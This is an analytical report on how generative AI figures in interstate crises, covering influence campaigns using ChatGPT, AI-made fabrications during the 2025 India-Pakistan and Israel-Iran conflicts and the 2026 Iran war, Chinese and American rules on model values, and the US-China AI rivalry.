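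The Category 5 rating is weak evidence of what AI can do. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material. The hoax spread because a school held a real event and journalists covered it. It also drew on an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, and a far-right politician was probably easy to persuade.

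The Burke Institute campaign also made limited use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the campaign's website, which claimed an Israeli address and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Investigators checked 36 articles attributed to such experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Most of the posts got few views, although the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

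AI contributed more to the Iranian campaign, which focused mainly on the war between the United States and Iran. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though follower counts do not measure how many people read the articles. The campaign's social media comments attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier, an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept.

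The Iranian campaign's motive is less clear. OpenAI could not identify who ran it but thought it looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire. If so, the people writing the propaganda may not have shared the ideology it served.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also uploaded reports on a wider effort to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. CyberScoop reports that this effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models, so ChatGPT's refusal may not have prevented much.

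OpenAI knew of only one ChatGPT account behind all this activity, which shows how little of a campaign a single company may see. Companies publish what they catch, and they are less likely to catch operators who are careful or who run a model on their own computers. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work. Operators, meanwhile, exaggerate their campaigns' effects. The Russians claimed credit in their internal reports for events they had not caused.

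### What stands between AI use and a crisis

To cause a crisis between states, a movement must usually be able to carry out an attack or a hoax. It must also get a government's attention and persuade it that a rival state was responsible.

AI helps least with the practical part of an attack. When Boko Haram's Islamic State faction wanted to cross trenches, it used AI to learn how to jump them on motorcycles, as someone had done in a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The fighters still had to practice after getting instructions, and few groups can lose that many people in training. Attackers also need materials that a chatbot cannot supply, and these can attract police attention.

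People can learn skills in war zones that a chatbot can't teach, such as how to use a weapon under fire or adapt when the enemy responds. Kempkey and colleagues cite Mexican drug cartels as an example of armed groups gaining such skills. The cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In 2025 Ukrainian counterintelligence was reportedly investigating whether people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot explain the earlier growth in attacks. Cartels want money rather than a new social order, but an ideological movement could gain skills in the same way.

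Extremist groups can also carry out drone attacks like the following one without AI, because they need people who can fly and arm the drones but not a language model. Boko Haram's Islamic State faction used four drones carrying grenades in an attempted attack on a Nigerian military base. According to ActsSocial's *Digital Shadows*, this was the first time the faction had used drones for a direct attack rather than only for surveillance.

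Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread from war zones so far, but knowledge of AI has not. Juelich's interviews suggest that the two are now spreading together. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, visited the factions' camps to teach commanders how to use chatbots. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Juelich thinks AI skills are spreading through the same routes that knowledge of weapons and drones has long followed. If so, a movement with experienced fighters and foreign contacts would gain more from AI than an isolated sympathiser with the same chatbot.

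Propagandists have more trouble than bombers getting a government's attention. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help influence operations produce more content but could not solve their main problem, which was getting it in front of people in a credible way. Most later campaigns received low ratings, which supports his view. Fake accounts reached fewer people than stories placed in established outlets, and an editor still has to accept those stories. However, a government may learn about a campaign that the public ignored, because OpenAI shares its findings with the authorities. A failed attempt to persuade voters could therefore still damage relations between the state behind it and the state it targeted.

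A physical attack attracts attention immediately, with or without AI. In September 2026 British authorities detained a group of men after three suspicious vans were seen heading for RAF Fairford, an English air base where American bombers were stationed. The authorities linked the incident to Iran, which denied involvement, and the United States withdrew the bombers. *US charges 3 men with plotting terror attacks* (Sisak, Neumeister and Tucker, 2026) describes the methods alleged in the American charges, which were old-fashioned. Prosecutors say one man passed messages to the plotters in coded phone calls to his family from a New York jail.

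The Fairford case shows how readily governments can connect a few individuals to a hostile state. The US Department of Justice's *Three Iranian-Backed Operatives Indicted For Their Roles In Nearly 20 Terrorist Attacks* (2026) presents the suspects as part of a long campaign, and that history made the accusation easier to believe. Withdrawing aircraft and prosecuting suspects are restrained responses. But Washington and Tehran were already in open conflict, so the case is weak evidence of how two governments at peace would react.

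A movement without a state behind it would have to fake that connection. None of these influence campaigns aimed to do so. The Russian operators hid their nationality so that readers would trust them. OpenAI found that the people behind the Burke Institute asked ChatGPT to remove signs that a Russian had written their posts. An article on the site, which ChatGPT did not write, still used a Slavic word for Germany's "traffic-light" coalition that a German or English speaker would be very unlikely to choose. Someone trying to start a quarrel could instead add clues that pointed to another country, but payments, travel and network records are also evidence, and they are harder to fake convincingly.

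### More capable actors, or cheaper work

On one reading, AI lets more people do serious harm. Kempkey and colleagues argue that it gives a lone attacker something like a human adviser without the risk of betrayal. They think AI-assisted planning will probably lead to more attempts and more successes, though physical obstacles limit how destructive the attacks can be. The Boko Haram evidence supports this only in part, because it suggests that an established armed group became more skilled, but not that people who previously couldn't fight became able to.

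The other reading is that AI mostly makes familiar work easier. OpenAI found it striking that the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Linvill compared the Russians to office workers looking for a shortcut, and their use of ChatGPT helped get them caught. This reading fits the propaganda evidence better, except perhaps for the Iranian articles. It is less certain for violence, because the public evidence is very incomplete and Juelich's interviewees described practical gains.

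Researchers could help decide between the two readings by comparing ICCT's count with plots from before chatbots were common. If the comparison showed that more people without training or accomplices now get close to carrying out an attack, it would suggest that AI is adding capable actors. A rise in plotters who merely consulted a chatbot would not suggest this.

Baele expects AI to strengthen both extremists and strong states, since security services can use the same technology to find extremist material. A movement may therefore gain most where the state is weak, as in parts of northeast Nigeria. It would have more difficulty provoking a crisis between two well-equipped governments that can investigate an incident before they respond.

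AI could still make a crisis more likely by making hoaxes cheaper to produce, and so more frequent. If each hoax had a one in a thousand chance of provoking a government into a hostile response, ten independent attempts a year would give about a 1% chance of at least one such response, while 500 would give about 39%. The chance per attempt would probably fall as officials grew used to hoaxes, but they might also become slower to believe a genuine warning.

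## Recent crises between states in which AI-made material circulated

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days the following month. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In all three conflicts, AI-made images and videos reached millions of people while governments were deciding whether to escalate.

A fabrication can affect a crisis by frightening or enraging the public, by making it harder for leaders to back down, or by leading them to order an attack they would not otherwise have ordered. In these conflicts, fabrications clearly reached the public and confused many people. There is little evidence on whether they made it harder for leaders to back down, and no public evidence so far shows that a leader ordered an attack because of AI-made material.

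### India and Pakistan before generative AI

Militant attacks in India have repeatedly brought India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, into confrontation. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilised its army, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border to face it. According to Kellogg Insight, Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, had sponsored the gunmen, and the redeployment distracted Pakistan's army from suppressing other militants whom the ISI supported. The attack helped those militants even though the two countries did not go to war.

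In November 2008, gunmen attacked Mumbai while Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, was seeking better relations with India. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, but did not strike back. During the attack, a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister reportedly called Zardari and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. If the reports are right, an impersonator affected a nuclear-armed state's military readiness years before AI could convincingly clone a voice.

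India responded more forcefully to later attacks, as accounts by South Asian Voices (2025) and in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) show:

| Crisis | Attack | India's military response |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Parliament in New Delhi | Large mobilisation |
| 2008 | Mumbai | No strike |
| 2016 | Uri, 19 soldiers killed | Raids across the Line of Control in Kashmir |
| 2019 | Pulwama, 40 paramilitary troops killed | Airstrike on undisputed Pakistani territory |
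| 2025 | Pahalgam, 26 people killed | Missile and drone strikes deep inside Pakistan |

India's responses to attacks were becoming harsher before generative AI was widespread. Death tolls do not explain the trend, since the 2025 attack killed fewer people than the one in 2019. By 2025 both countries also had weapons they had lacked in 2019. The existing trend and the new weapons could explain the greater violence of 2025 without any contribution from AI.

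### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow popular with tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. A group called the Resistance Front claimed responsibility and then retracted the claim. India accused Pakistan of backing the attack. Pakistan denied the accusation, called the attack a false-flag operation and offered to join an investigation. India refused the offer. India suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers between the two countries, and Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft.

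Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Both sides launched drones over the next two days. Early on 10 May, India hit at least eleven military sites, including Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles at Indian bases. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, but *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes the fighting as the worst direct violence between the two countries since their 1999 war over Kargil.

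### What people shared, and why

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, analysed 1,200 posts from several platforms. Recycled footage was the most common kind of false material on both sides, but some AI-made items spread very widely. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by a research group that studies extremism, measured the reach of other false posts on X. Together the two studies allow a rough comparison, which also shows how long X's users took to attach a correction, known as a Community Note:

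| False item | How people made it | Views of one post | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins | AI image | 9.6 million | None |
| Karachi's port in flames | Footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Pakistani forces in action | Video game clip in a montage | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| Pakistani general admitting the loss of two jets | Old video altered with AI | 824,800 | None |
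| Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | Video altered with AI | 793,300 | Within a day |

The AI image of the stadium reached the most people, but a clip of an unrelated plane crash was also widely seen. Without AI, people would probably have shared more old footage, so AI's contribution is smaller than the view counts for AI-made material suggest. Corrections were inconsistent for every kind of material. Of the 437 posts on X that Khan and colleagues checked, only 73 (17%) carried a corrective note.

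Some of the people spreading falsehoods in this crisis between nuclear-armed states were open about their nationalist motives and did not need to hide or invent an identity. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist outlet with more than 450,000 followers on X, advised them: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it" (quoted in Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls*, 2025). Other Indian users called themselves an electronic warfare arm of the motherland, according to Khan and colleagues. It is less clear who made the AI items they shared.

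Falsehoods also moved from social media to established institutions. ISD found that at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on Karachi's port, and an Indian cabinet minister shared one such report. The port's account, apparently hacked, then announced heavy damage. The video game clip came from an official Pakistani government account.

Officials corrected some of these claims. The Indian government's press office said it had countered at least seven pieces of misinformation. The Indian navy said it had prepared to strike Karachi but had never done so, according to South Asian Voices. The Indian air force denied a rumour that it had bombed a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. On 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, Khan and colleagues detected a coordinated campaign claiming a radiation leak in Pakistan. The campaign used old photographs of Covid patients and a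 forged government letter.

### Whether fabrications changed decisions in May 2025

*The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (Khan, 2025), by one of the same researchers, argues that the propaganda was deliberate and that social media and mainstream newsrooms helped it spread. The longer report cites an analysis by Indian journalists, which concluded that people timed falsehoods to push both governments into more belligerent positions. This is good evidence that people tried to pressure the governments, but not that leaders gave in.

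Fabrications appear to have had little effect on India's decision to launch its first strike. Christopher Clary notes in his Stimson Center study that after the Pahalgam attack, the debate was about how India would strike, not whether it would. India then waited 15 days, compared with 12 in 2019 and 11 in 2016, so the many false posts did not visibly speed up its response.

Later decisions also have more ordinary explanations. An Indian air marshal said India attacked the airbases because of "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. Millions of people saw false reports of a naval attack on Karachi, but neither navy joined the fighting. Pakistan's leaders could easily check whether their largest port was on fire and ask their general whether he had admitted losing two jets.

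Most of the best-known fabrications from May 2025 showed events that the government most likely to retaliate could check for itself. A fabrication about the other side's secret preparations, as in Johnson's scenarios of catalytic war, would be harder to disprove. The lack of a visible effect in May 2025 is therefore more reassuring about fake battle scenes than about fake intelligence.

McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* and similarly concluded that, in the crisis as a whole, the governments mainly escalated on purpose. Interviewees said the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources to trust. McClafferty thinks disinformation could have accelerated inadvertent escalation, although none occurred.

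McClafferty finds that the greatest risk of escalation came from a real event, the Indian strike on the Nur Khan base. The base is close to the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear command, so Pakistan could have taken the strike as preparation for an attack on its ability to retaliate. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that this was not India's intention.

The United States also seems to have reacted to military events. Vice President JD Vance said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business", but on 9 May he called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, because of alarming intelligence. Different press accounts attribute the alarm to an Indian missile launch or to fears about Pakistan's nuclear forces, not to anything online.

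An official denial did more visible damage than any AI fabrication. Pakistan appears to have sent drones into India on the night of 7 May but publicly denied doing so. India struck Pakistani air defences the next morning and regarded this as a proportionate reply. Pakistanis who believed their government saw the strike as an unprovoked second attack. Stimson Center research found that some members of Pakistan's elite privately complained that their government should already have hit back. The denial therefore made it harder for Pakistan's government to defend restraint at home.

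Denials can also give leaders more room to back down. In the Stimson Center's *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022), a panelist suggested that Pakistan had limited what its public knew about some incidents partly to avoid pressure to act against India. In 2025, India did not confirm until June that it had lost fighter jets, and both governments declared victory. False stories of victory may have made the ceasefire easier to accept by letting each public believe its side had won. They could also have made the ceasefire look like a betrayal to anyone who believed that Indian troops had captured Islamabad. No study has measured which effect was stronger.

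McClafferty found that experts on each side thought their own country had successfully controlled the escalation. These beliefs could encourage both countries to take greater risks in the next confrontation, which one interviewee said "will not start from zero".

The public felt the effects sooner. *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026), by the Pakistani advocacy group Digital Rights Foundation, reports that disinformation made the conflict harder on the people living through it. New India Abroad's *No truce in India Pakistan disinformation war* cites a count of 64 in-person hate speech events between 22 April and 2 May. The massacre itself could explain many of these events, so the count does not show how much online falsehoods contributed.

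### Israel and Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and Iran replied with missiles and drones. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

AI-made material about the Israel-Iran war reached far more people than the items from India and Pakistan. According to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, the three most viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views in total. Many fabrications exaggerated Iran's military power or showed invented damage in Israel. Pro-Israeli accounts mostly shared old clips of protests in Iran as new signs of opposition to the regime. EDMO (2025), a European fact-checking network, counted 1,502 fact-checks by its members that month, of which 212 (14%) concerned this war, compared with 147 on Ukraine.

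State media helped spread the material. EDMO's *The first AI war* describes how Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, published a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv and quickly deleted it. Others used AI-made pictures of trucks to support a false rumour that Pakistan had sent Iran 750 ballistic missiles. The rumour could have widened the war if Israel had believed it, but Israel did not attack Pakistan.

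Eurovision News Spotlight's *Old and AI-generated content circulates amid Middle East conflict* reports that an image on X with 4.5 million views carried a caption announcing that Iran had launched missiles at Israel, though no one had yet confirmed a launch. The post was well timed to cause alarm, but Israel had its own missile-detection systems and was already at war, so it had little reason to act on the picture. A government with poor warning systems, or one still hoping to avoid a war, might be more vulnerable.

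The fabrications described here spread after Israel had started the war with a planned attack, so they do not explain why it began. They could still have affected later decisions, but the real strikes gave both governments far stronger reasons to fight.

The effects on Iranian civilians are better documented. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) found that decades of official lies had led many Iranians to assume that their government was inventing deaths from the June 2025 bombing. People also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague or came at night during an internet blackout. Fake AI-made emergency alerts circulated alongside real ones. Someone who dismissed a real warning could die, even if no leader saw the fakes. AI added to the confusion, but much of it came from the blackout and earlier lies.

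### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet, reported that by mid-June the United States and Iran had agreed to end the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Tension continued, and on 27 November Patrika's *होर्मुज में धमाका* (2026), a Hindi news report, reported a claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that a tanker had broken their rules in the strait, hit a mine and exploded. A fabricated video of an incident at sea might be more convincing than one of damage to a stadium, because outsiders cannot check it as easily.

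Much of the AI-made material in this war came from people who wanted money. Copeland, reporting for BBC Verify in *AI generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*, found false videos and fabricated satellite images with hundreds of millions of views in total. Experts said online creators were profiting from them. X announced in response that it would temporarily stop paying creators who posted unlabelled AI-made war videos. This could discourage people who fake war footage for money, but it would not deter people who post it for a cause.

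X's chatbot, Grok, worsened some of the confusion. When users asked it to check a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, it told them in several cases that the video was real, according to UNB's *AI-generated Iran war videos*. Grok had also struggled to keep up with events in May 2025, ISD found.

Governments used AI openly too. The White House reportedly posted AI-made videos that combined footage of American airstrikes with popular video effects. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, seemed to speak Farsi, a language he does not know, in a 72-second video. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the footage was real and the voice was AI-made. In the video, he told Iranians to take to the streets soon and "finish the job" of overthrowing their government.

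Netanyahu's video is the clearest example in these conflicts of a government using AI to try to change another country's political system. It could have increased the fear of subversion that Walt linked to wars after revolutions. But Israel and the United States were already bombing Iran, which gave its leaders much stronger evidence of hostility than any video. AI made the appeal more direct, but it was not the source of the policy behind it, and Netanyahu could have used an interpreter instead.

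Some people also dismissed authentic evidence as AI-made. American strikes on the first day hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them children. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-made. Investigators later confirmed that it was authentic, according to Rigot. Such doubts could weaken public pressure on an attacker to stop, giving its leaders more freedom to continue. They could also enrage people who see strangers dismiss their dead as fake. The accusation spread, but the case does not show that it changed American or Iranian policy.

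### Fabrications between periods of fighting

The campaign against India continued after the ceasefire. A cluster of X accounts posted AI-made videos, false quotes and forged letters, and BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, traced the accounts to Pakistan. Hours after an Indian pilot died in a crash at the Dubai Air Show in November 2025, someone posted a deepfake of India's air chief criticising the government for buying Indian-made jets. The accounts' location does not show whether the Pakistani state directed them.

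A year later, fact-checkers found a deepfake in which an Indian defence analyst said that an attack on Indian paramilitary police in Kulgam, Kashmir, was a false-flag operation. Anika K (2026), in *Defence Expert Praful Bakshi Didn’t Call Kulgam Attack a ‘False Flag Operation’*, exposed it on 12 November. The claim matched what Pakistan had said about Pahalgam, and hearing it from an Indian expert would have made Pakistan's position more believable. The deepfake is unlikely to have fooled Indian investigators, who had their own evidence, but it could have hardened views in Pakistan and made the public there less likely to accept an Indian accusation.

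Fact-checkers exposed some fabrications within hours. On 16 November 2026 a video seemed to show damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, after a Ukrainian drone attack that day. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) identified it as AI-made the same day. Russia controls the bridge and could inspect it, so the video would probably not have misled Russian commanders even if the correction had come later.

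AI-made fabrications could do more harm in other rivalries. Kempkey and colleagues class India and Pakistan as a high-risk pair because, for the first time, the two are backed by opposing great powers. American diplomacy helped end the fighting between them in May 2025. If the outside powers took opposite sides in a future crisis, a fabrication might cause harm by misleading just one of several governments, and the governments would have more trouble agreeing on what had happened.

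### Why the effect on leaders is hard to measure

Three conflicts are too few to rule out even a large effect. If AI-made material had a 50% chance of changing an important military decision in each conflict, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that it changed none in all three. The conflicts are also not fully independent, since two of them involved the same main opponents.

Secrecy makes it harder to know whether fakes influenced leaders. India took almost a month to confirm that it had lost aircraft, although outsiders had already largely established this from photographs and wreckage. A government would have even more reason to hide that a fake video had nearly provoked it. McClafferty's interviewees included former diplomats and officers, who could describe how the two countries saw the crisis but may not have known what information reached the leaders. Successful handling is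 also hard to detect, because an official who recognises a fake and deletes it leaves little evidence.

Governments' records could eventually narrow the possible explanations for the May 2025 crisis, although nobody can observe how it would have unfolded without AI. Logs of intelligence reports would show which fabrications officials saw, when they recognised them as fake and what orders leaders gave in between. A fabrication could not have caused an order given before it appeared. If an order came soon afterwards, historians would still need minutes or messages to tell whether leaders had believed the fabrication, used it as an excuse, or acted for other reasons.

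## Governments that write their values into AI and compete over it

Fabricated videos usually appear once a crisis has begun, but governments influence AI much earlier, by deciding what a model may say about politics. If each side's models came to reflect its official ideology, a rival might fear the models themselves. China and the United States already have rules about the values in AI, though their rules work very differently.

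### What governments require of models

China's rules are the most detailed. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and lists 31 kinds of risky content. Eight of these count as violations of the "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, inciting separatism, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. The other 23 cover matters such as discrimination, privacy and trade secrets, which also worry regulators elsewhere.

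The standard requires a company to test its model against these values with at least 2,000 questions, including 50 or more for each kind of core-values violation, and to update the questions every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that avoided politics altogether would also break the rules.

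DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated it, thinks it is unclear whether officials can enforce its stricter provisions in such a competitive industry. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration that China requires before a public launch, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

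The American rules apply only to what the federal government buys. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology and criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models on the private market, so it sets no test like China's for public chatbots.

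OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo the White House budget office issued on 11 December, made neutrality a condition of new contracts. It lets agencies ask vendors about training abroad and about changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the memo in May. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable, so the rules are weakest for the models most likely to advise officials in a crisis.

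The Trump administration also wants other countries to use American AI. According to ExecutiveGov, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made international leadership one of three pillars, and recommended that the federal government buy only from developers whose models are "free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI on the same day as the procurement order. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, "and neither do other countries".

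Other governments have tied AI to their values. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists democracy and the rule of law among the things it protects. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin complained that Western models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and said Russia could not accept a foreign monopoly in AI. The American memo's question about foreign regulators could apply to changes made for the European Union as well as for China.

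### Whether models differ by country

Chinese models differ most clearly from Western ones in what they refuse to discuss. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of them, compared with 0% to 3% for Western ones, according to CEIAS. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. These gaps shrank on less sensitive questions, so censorship probably explains much of what weaker technology cannot. However, Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, so the results may not show how the 2025 standard has changed Chinese models.

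Chinese and American models express similar general values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two standard surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to play a Chinese person, changed this only slightly.

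Tests of party politics show similar clustering. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) placed five models on the economic left in English, Spanish and French. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3% of models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the same political map. These findings lend some support to Trump's complaint about bias, although his order names only one ideology as an example, so vendors can infer which kind of bias he objects to most.

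The language of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the model's origin does. For *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), Guey, Zhang and colleagues collected 19,712 answers about tensions between the United States and China. They gave the models each claim and its reverse, so a model that agreed with everything would score as neutral. The developer's country, the language and the subject affected the answers about equally. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China when asked in Mandarin.

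Taiwan AI Labs found a similar pattern in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared 7,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI model. DeepSeek-R1 showed the most bias in the simplified characters used in mainland China, less in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and almost none in English. Another OpenAI model did part of the scoring, which may have affected the comparison between the two companies but does not easily explain why DeepSeek-R1's answers varied so much by language.

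Propaganda in the training text may be one reason American models also shift in Mandarin. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from China's state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. A government that fills the internet with its views can therefore influence a rival's models without regulating them.

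Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* that a model's stance appears to reflect its makers' worldview. That seems right for subjects that a government polices, but doubtful for morality in general. The policed subjects, however, include some of the most dangerous ones. China's standard forbids inciting separatism, and Beijing regards Taiwanese independence as separatism. In a crisis over Taiwan, people in China and the United States could get incompatible answers from their chatbots about who was in the right, even if the models agreed about fairness or family.

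Such answers might harden opinion on both sides. There is less reason to think the models would give the two governments different military advice, because the developer's country did not reliably predict how readily a model escalated in simulated crises.

### A new Cold War, or a contest for power and markets

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls the rivalry between the United States and China "Cold War II" and describes Xi Jinping as a Marxist-Leninist who hopes to eclipse Mao. Some AI companies also present the competition as one between political systems. In a statement of 14 May 2026 that Ferguson quotes, Anthropic said it was essential to stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party", and it wanted the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

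One important weakness of the Cold War comparison is that the Soviet Union wanted other countries to adopt its kind of society, while China's AI rules are mainly designed to control what people inside China read. Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese models built for users at home differ from those built for users abroad, which suggests that companies do not simply export the domestic version. Chinese models that answer surveys like Americans are also a poor way to spread Chinese values.

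Power and money alone explain much of the rivalry. In its statement, which is largely about chips, Anthropic predicted that tighter restrictions would give the United States about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would benefit from those restrictions whatever China's government believed. Its fear of authoritarian AI may be sincere, but its language is weak evidence that the rivalry is ideological.

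The 2026 dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, combines commerce and ideology. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using distillation to "illicitly extract the innovations of American companies". On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

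On its face, this is a dispute over copying, which the two sides could settle with payments, limits on access or better technical protection. Settling it becomes harder if Americans see the copying as a victory for authoritarianism, because compromise then looks like a betrayal of principle. Distillation might even make Chinese models' answers reflect more American values, since training a model on another's answers may pass on some of the values in them. Nobody has shown that this explains the survey results, which could also come from training on English text.

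Other critics argue that a race for AI is itself the main danger. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a game-theory paper in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would make war between great powers more likely and undermine liberal democracy. If they are right, a country that raced to protect its democracy could damage it.

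Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger to what leaders may believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. If leaders expect the first state to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they will race to build it, whether or not they are right. Officials spread this belief when they talk of "global AI dominance", as the White House did in March 2026. But such talk cannot be the only cause of the danger, because calmer language would not remove the gap in chips between the United States and China.

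Researchers also disagree about whether slowing down would help. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states will misjudge each other's abilities. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies that fierce competition already makes companies neglect safety, and that the consequences of this neglect will get worse as AI improves. Brundage has the stronger case if rivals keep their progress secret, because Kreps's argument depends on openness.

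### When waiting looks too costly

Ideology could turn this competition into a crisis if a government expected a rival's lead in AI to end its own political system. The government would then face an extreme version of the commitment problem, in which a rising rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future power against other states.

Suppose a state is considering an attack on a rival's AI programme. The attack has a 60% chance of preventing a decisive lead. Retaliation would do the attacker 0.1 units of harm, on a scale where losing its political system counts as 1. If the rival's lead would only mean worse terms of trade, a harm of 0.2, the attack is worthwhile only if the state is more than 83% sure that the lead is coming. If the lead would end the state's political system, the attack is worthwhile once the state is more than 17% sure. Two governments with the same intelligence about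 a rival could therefore make opposite decisions because they expect different amounts of harm from its success.

Ferguson thinks China may already be reasoning this way. Anthropic's model Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one 27 years old, and China had nothing comparable. Ferguson likens the situation to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. He suggests that Beijing might take control of Taiwan's advanced chip factories before the United States can use its advantage. It might manage this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving Washington to decide whether to resist.

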